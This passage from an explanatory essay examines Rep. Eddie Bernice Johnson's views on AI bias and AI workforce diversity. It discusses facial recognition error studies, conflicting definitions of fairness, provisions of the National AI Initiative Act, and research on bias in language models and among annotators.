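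Johnson's list was slightly narrower than NIST's. It covered human, organizational and technical factors "involved in the development of AI systems," while NIST's also included how people used them. She recognized that bias could make existing inequalities worse, but she treated inequality more as an effect of AI than as a cause of its errors.

### Did facial recognition get better?

Joy Buolamwini, who testified at the 2019 hearing, began her research after face analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She tested commercial systems that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. She told the committee that an Amazon product made no errors on white men but got 31 percent of women of color wrong. In later testimony, Buolamwini (2020) said the systems from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all had error rates of 1 percent or less for lighter-skinned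 men, while the highest error rate for darker-skinned women was over 30 percent.

Buolamwini's method was as important as her numbers, because a test that compares all men with all women, or all lighter faces with all darker ones, averages the worst results with better ones. She instead compared combinations of skin type and gender, an idea she took from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on discrimination against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Microsoft and IBM improved their products after her findings, while Amazon attacked her methods.

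But guessing a person's gender is different from recognizing the person. NIST tests recognition, and its results support Johnson's June 2022 statement that accuracy had improved "by leaps and bounds." When NIST had systems search a large database for another photo of the same person, the best ones failed 4 percent of the time in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018.

Unequal error rates were harder to eliminate. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos. When deciding whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces, though some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. Later tests have also found differences in false matches, even as overall accuracy has improved. False matches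 are the errors that matter most in policing, because they can make an innocent person a suspect.

Johnson's statement is consistent with these results. She wrote that there was "still a lot of work to be done" on accuracy and bias, and she did not repeat the stronger claim by Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the 2022 hearing, that accuracy across demographic groups had "improved dramatically." Her main concern was now privacy. She asked how long a company could keep someone's photo after they changed their mind, and whether a third party should be able to buy a voice print without consent. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* the week before, and she described the moment as "grave" for privacy.

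Evidence at the hearing supported the shift. Candice Wright of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said 18 of the 24 largest agencies used facial recognition. According to the House Science Committee, several had to poll employees to find out which outside systems they were using. Greater accuracy doesn't solve that problem, as Whittaker had warned in 2019. But bias still matters, because if police search a database with an algorithm that produces more false matches for Black faces, the surveillance disproportionately harms Black people.

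### Minority communities and the law

Johnson spoke openly of racial discrimination, but she did not name any racial group in her statements on bias. She wrote of "structural inequalities" and of results that were "systemically prejudiced." Her witnesses were much more direct. Whittaker told the committee that facial recognition failed to detect Black faces and that medical systems didn't work for dark-skinned patients. Buolamwini described in written testimony a transgender Uber driver who had to pass more than 100 identity checks in 18 months and lost access to work when the photos didn't match. Johnson may have chosen general terms to win Republican support for a bill, though she never explained her choice.

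Several provisions on bias did become law in the National AI Initiative Act, as the United States Code records. The federal strategic plan for AI must set goals for supporting research on bias and making representative data sets available. The White House office for the initiative must consult civil rights and disability rights organizations, and the national advisory committee must include members who represent such groups.

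The provision closest to Johnson's policing example created an advisory subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. It advises the president on bias, data security, the adoption of AI by police and the protection of civil rights. On facial recognition, it is to consider whether government use takes ethics into account and needs "additional oversight, controls, and limitations." The subcommittee cannot impose any of these. The Act also does not forbid biased systems or give patients and job applicants a new right to sue over unfair treatment by such systems.

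### Was she too quick to call it discrimination?

Johnson never said what counts as a fair result, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a system flags patients likely to become seriously ill. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 will fall ill, and in another group of 1,000, 200 will. In each group, the system flags 80 percent of the people who will fall ill, and 80 percent of those it flags do fall ill. It treats the groups equally by these two measures, but it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 healthy people in the first group, or 20 percent, and 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5 percent. No adjustment can make all three figures equal across the groups while their illness rates differ and the system makes mistakes.

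The health system's predictions of cost also passed one such test, since Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year. Obermeyer and his colleagues acknowledged that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness and chose theirs based on the program's purpose. It existed to help sick people, so they compared how sick the patients were. This approach works well in medicine, where the purpose is fairly clear. It helps less in policing or lending, where people disagree about the purpose, and Johnson's call to remove "harmful bias" leaves others to make the hard decision about what counts as fair.

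Critics can also point out that the alternative to a biased algorithm is often a biased person. The health study partly supports this. Doctors made the final decision on many patients and could have corrected the scores, but the group they enrolled was 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent, so a better algorithm would have done more for Black patients than the doctors did. This is an argument against abandoning AI, but Johnson never proposed abandoning it, and the result supports her demand for testing and repair.

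Finally, some unequal results have causes other than prejudice. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries. It reached over 20 percent more men than women, mainly because other advertisers had driven up the price of reaching young women. Nobody had tried to exclude women. They were still harmed because fewer of them saw the ad, but hiring less prejudiced programmers wouldn't have corrected that. This counts against Johnson's 2019 explanation and fits her 2022 explanation.

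### Bias in language models

All of Johnson's examples predate ChatGPT, but researchers have found similar problems in later language models. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower than comparable white men. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Amazon's old tool had penalized women, so the direction of a bias can reverse from one generation of systems to the next. Johnson had allowed for this in 2022 when she wrote that AI could worsen existing inequalities "or create new ones."

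In medicine, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency room cases, changing only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply. But researchers can test any new model the same way, by changing one detail and comparing the answers, without access to the company's code or data.

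## Why did she want a more diverse AI workforce?

Johnson's main reason was that the country was wasting talent it needed. She made this argument for years about science and engineering as a whole, but she seldom applied it to AI. She addressed who does AI research most clearly in one sentence of her bill. She also used "workforce" to mean the much larger number of people whose jobs AI might change.

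### The people whose jobs AI might change

In her statement for the hearing of September 24, 2019, Johnson said it was understandable that many Americans feared AI and robots would make their jobs obsolete. She wrote that heavy investment by Britain, Germany and China had created pressure to "race headlong" into widespread use of AI, but added, "I want to urge caution." She wanted the country to learn from earlier technological disruptions and weigh the risks before adopting AI widely.

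Six months later, when she introduced her bill, she said the United States "must act now" to secure its lead in AI. The two positions are compatible because she wanted faster research but less careless adoption. In September she wrote that just because an AI system might seem able to do a task didn't mean it could or should, "at least not without a human still in the loop."

Her remedy was more research, which could help employers understand what AI does well and badly, and how to fit it into a job so that it makes the worker more valuable. It could also find better ways to retrain people and show students which occupations were growing. She didn't discuss who would pay for the retraining or what would happen to people who couldn't find new work.

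Johnson also left out a problem that her committee had heard about in June. Meredith Whittaker testified that AI was already changing jobs by giving employers more control. According to the House Science Committee, she described an Amazon warehouse system that tracked workers through wrist sensors, warned them when they fell behind and could fire them automatically. Retraining doesn't help someone who still has a job but must work under such a system. Another House committee handles labor law, which may be why Johnson kept to research.

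At the same June hearing, Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether AI's effects on jobs would fall evenly across regions, ethnic groups and sexes. Jack Clark replied that nobody had the data to say. He wanted a proper study before Congress decided what to teach children. Johnson's bill required one from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and they published it in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. The final law also requires the initiative's outside advisers to consider displaced workers. Under the United States Code, their advice must cover training for jobs that can support a person, particularly for minorities, Native Americans, people with low incomes and people with disabilities.

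### What she said about the people who build AI

Johnson said much less about this subject in her AI statements. In 2018 she asked for broad participation in AI, without saying whose. When she introduced her bill in March 2020, the House Science Committee (2020) quoted her as wanting "the education and training of an AI workforce." She used the same phrase in July and again in December, in a joint statement with Frank Lucas that the House Science Committee (2020) released after the House vote. She didn't mention in any of the three statements who should get the training. In her article in The Hill, she discusses biased systems but not the people who make them.

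At the two hearings where she discussed the causes of bias, Johnson came closer to saying that the industry should hire different people, but she didn't say so. In 2019 she blamed the personal biases of "the humans behind the algorithms," and in 2022 she called for an inclusive process of writing and testing AI.

Her bill was more direct. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the eighth of its nine findings is that AI research doesn't have "the gender and racial diversity of the American population as a whole." It adds that the field was failing to keep its researchers and to support the teachers the next generation of students would need. Johnson was responsible for this finding as lead sponsor, but the bill also had Republican cosponsors. The finding treats the lack of diversity as a problem but doesn't explain why it is one.

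### Her case for diversity in science

Her reasons have to be drawn from what she said about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in general. She came closest to connecting AI with diversity in STEM on May 9, 2019, seven weeks before the AI ethics hearing. In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for Hearing on Achieving a Diverse STEM Workforce* (2019), she warned that China was investing heavily in science and advancing in quantum computing and AI. She said the country needed more scientists and engineers to respond and could not succeed while leaving behind "so much of our nation's brainpower."

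She cited figures showing how little had changed since the committee's last hearing on the subject, in March 2010. Women's share of bachelor's degrees in physics was 20 percent then and 19 percent in 2019. Black men's share of engineering degrees was still 3 percent. Hispanic women earned less than 2 percent of bachelor's degrees in computer science. Meanwhile, the Census Bureau expected most Americans to be non-white by 2045.

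That week she had introduced the STEM Opportunities Act with Lucas. It was her "marquee" bill on diversity, as Schwarber (2019) described it in *Johnson Revives Marquee STEM Diversity Bill*, and similar legislation had come before every Congress since 2007. According to a House Science Committee release on the 2021 version, the bill would have done the following:

- Federal agencies would collect data on the race and sex of the people who receive research grants, and on university faculty.
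- Researchers with caregiving duties could get extra time to finish their grants.
- Grant reviewers would get guidance on reducing the effects of implicit bias.
- NSF could pay universities to expand proven methods of recruiting and keeping minority students and faculty.

In March 2021 she and Mike Waltz, a Florida Republican, introduced a companion bill on minority-serving institutions, which include historically Black colleges and tribal colleges. The House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Introduces MSI STEM Achievement Act* (2021) explains that federal auditors would list the grant programs meant for these institutions and recommend how agencies could help more of them win funding. Both bills passed the House, according to UNCF, which raises scholarship money for Black students. Congress included versions of both in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

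Johnson made the same case for a larger bill to expand NSF. In *On the National Science Foundation for the Future Act* (2021), she argued that the country couldn't compete with China unless it made fuller use of its own STEM talent. Three months later, in *Statement by Chairwoman Eddie Bernice Johnson (D-TX) on H.R. 2225* (2021), she named women, people of color and rural students among those who should contribute more. Neither text mentions AI, but she evidently thought the general argument applied to it as it did to other fields.

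### What became law

The National AI Initiative Act has no findings section, so it leaves out the bill's sentence about gender and racial diversity. Congress also dropped one of the bill's four purposes, to "maximize the benefits" of AI for all Americans, and added another, to coordinate civilian, military and intelligence research.

The Act addressed the concern about diversity by directing how money is spent. NSF must fund education projects that support a "diverse workforce pipeline" and fair access to AI lessons in schools for historically underrepresented groups. It must also use its existing programs to increase participation in AI, including by women, minorities and people with disabilities, the groups covered by a 1980 equal opportunity law. The national AI research institutes, which are university-led partnerships, must support workforce development that brings in more people from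 underrepresented communities.

The most concrete provision gives universities up to three years of salary for each new AI professor they hire. A university qualifies if it is a minority-serving institution, is in a state that gets little NSF research money, or belongs to the second tier of research universities. The money would therefore spread AI teaching to more places, whatever the race or sex of the professors.

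The Act authorized $868 million for all of NSF's AI work in 2021, rising to about $1.06 billion in 2025, but reserved no particular sum for these efforts and set no amount for later years. It also set no target for how diverse the field should become, so NSF could comply with modest programs.

### Talent and fairness

Johnson's most frequent argument was about talent. She said in a 2021 release that the lack of diversity was "a significant drag" on the country's capacity to innovate. Lucas made the same point in that release, calling for use of the "full talent pool." It is a good argument for winning votes from both parties because it promises to benefit the whole country.

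Figures on doctorates partly support this argument. In the Computing Research Association's surveys from the early 2020s, women earned between a fifth and a quarter of computing doctorates from North American universities. Most graduates came from abroad. Among US residents who earned AI doctorates in 2019, 2.4 percent were Black and 3.2 percent were Hispanic, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2021*. The country was drawing on a small part of its own population and filling the gap with foreign students, which works only as long as they want to come and can get visas.

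If the number of university places and jobs stays the same, though, recruiting from more groups doesn't produce more researchers. It can still produce better ones if discouragement or discrimination now keeps out people who would do the work better than those who get in. Johnson believed it did, and said that "study after study" had shown that the gap did not come from a lack of interest or talent. She overstated the point about interest, since surveys have regularly found that fewer girls than boys want a career in computing. But interest depends partly on what adults tell children, as Johnson knew from the counselor who had told her that girls couldn't be doctors.

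Georgia Tourassi told the June 2019 hearing that she had often been "the token woman" during three decades in the field. She considered it harder to sustain a diverse group of researchers than to recruit one. Clark thought the field started losing people earlier and wanted to reach students before college. Both could be right, and the Act has provisions for schools and for universities.

Johnson also thought it unfair for whole groups to miss out on good careers. In *The More Inclusion We Have in Science, the Better Outcomes We'll Get*, an interview published in Issues in Science and Technology near the end of her time in Congress, she looked back on the growth of the semiconductor industry and recalled saying from the beginning that women and minorities had to be "involved in all this excitement." She added that the technology could eliminate human talent or create new uses for it. That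 remark connects her two concerns about the workforce better than any of her AI statements, because people shut out of building a technology may still lose their jobs to it.

The fairness argument for diversity doesn't depend on evidence about innovation. Keeping a qualified person out of a well-paid field because of her sex is wrong even if the field would do just as well without her. Johnson gave this argument less weight in public, saying that the need for inclusion went "beyond enabling individuals to fulfill their dreams."

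### Would a more diverse workforce build fairer AI?

Whittaker told Johnson's committee that technology companies were "notoriously non-diverse" and that the share of women in computer science professions had fallen below its 1960 level. She said that women, people of color and gender minorities therefore had little influence over how AI worked, and that "this contributes to bias." Her comparison covered computing generally. For AI specifically, *Discriminating Systems* (2019), by Sarah Myers West, Whittaker and Kate Crawford, reported that women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google.

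These figures on who was missing don't show that those people would have built fairer systems. Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested that in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They had about 400 AI engineers each write a program to predict people's scores on a math test, and collected 8.2 million predictions. They randomly assigned the engineers to work with representative training data, biased data, or biased data along with either a reminder about bias or technical advice on dealing with it.

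Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the improvement from better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, by minority engineers, or by engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test of associations between gender and careers. These findings are a serious problem for the simple version of Whittaker's argument and for Johnson's 2019 emphasis on personal biases.

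But the experiment also found a benefit from diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging programs by people from different groups improved the predictions. Suppose someone's true score is 250. If two programs both predict 260, their average is still 10 points too high. If one predicts 260 and the other 244, the average is 252. This works even if neither engineer is especially fair or skilled, as long as their mistakes differ. A company would get the benefit only if it combined their work.

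The researchers also chose in advance what the programs should predict, so the experiment didn't test an important part of real projects. The hospital system that underestimated how sick Black patients were went wrong mainly at that step, by using cost as a measure of need. Someone who knew patients with little access to care might have objected. Nobody has shown that a more diverse team would have caught the error, but an experiment on finished programs can't rule it out.

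Joy Buolamwini's testimony somewhat supports this possibility. She traced part of the harm from AI to "privileged ignorance," meaning that most people in the field don't experience the harm and so don't look for it. She began her own research after software failed to detect her face. Johnson made a similar point about science in *Chairwoman Eddie Bernice Johnson (D-TX) Floor Statement for H.R. 204* (2021), saying that diverse perspectives lead to "new lines of inquiry." Buolamwini's story is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it is a believable account of how a problem gets noticed.

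Later research suggests that people's beliefs also affect how they label the examples from which AI learns. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people to judge whether online posts were toxic. Those who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. A company that checked only the race or sex of its labelers could miss the effect of their beliefs.

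The evidence supports including people with different experience and views more strongly than it supports expecting any group to write unbiased code. It also suggests that a company with bad data should fix the data first, whoever works there.

### Should programs be aimed at particular groups?

Critics object that such programs treat people as members of a group. A poor student from a white rural town may have had fewer chances to learn programming than a minority student from a wealthy suburb, and a program based on race would help the wrong one. Such programs also carry a legal risk, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023 and opponents of other race-based programs have relied on the same principle. Help based on income, location or parents' education would avoid both problems and might be more popular.

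The objection applies mainly to the grants for recruiting and keeping minority students and faculty. It applies less to the rest of Johnson's agenda, because collecting data gives nobody an advantage, extra time for caregivers would help fathers as well as mothers, and minority-serving institutions admit students of every race. She also wanted to help rural students.

The best defense of those grants is that some barriers, including the discrimination and harassment Johnson listed, depend on race or sex. A woman from a rich family might leave computer science because of harassment, and a scholarship for low-income students won't keep her there. This defense works only where the barrier exists, and showing that requires data, so the data collection in Johnson's bill is more important than it looks. In 2021 she told the House that women held 19 percent of full professorships in computer science.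 The numbers of Black and Hispanic professors were so small that NSF couldn't publish them without compromising the professors' privacy.

### What happened to the NSF programs

NSF started its INCLUDES initiative in 2016 to bring more people from underrepresented groups into science and engineering. The initiative funded networks of universities, schools, employers and nonprofits that worked together on this goal. NSF later renamed it the Eddie Bernice Johnson INCLUDES Initiative.

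The second Trump administration reversed this policy. In April 2025, NSF announced that its efforts to broaden participation must be open to all Americans and must not favor some groups over others. It began canceling grants that it said no longer fit its priorities. Many of these were on diversity, and some were INCLUDES awards. NSF said it would still follow the laws on participation in science, which include the provisions in Johnson's Act. But those laws let NSF choose the programs, so it could end an initiative named after her without clearly breaking the law she sponsored.

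In January 2026, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect ExpandAI, an NSF program for AI education and training, by writing it into law. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), the bill would widen access for minority-serving institutions, rural universities and students who are the first in their families to attend college. Including rural universities and first-generation students partly addresses the objection to programs based on race alone.

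The argument about talent has lasted better than the programs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, would give researchers and students access to computing power and data that few outside the largest companies can afford. Johnson's Act set up the task force that recommended this. The bill's findings attribute "insufficient diversity" among AI researchers to the lack of access, and describe the country's "full and diverse talent" as critical to its leadership. The House Science Committee Republicans announced in June 2026 that the committee had approved the bill.
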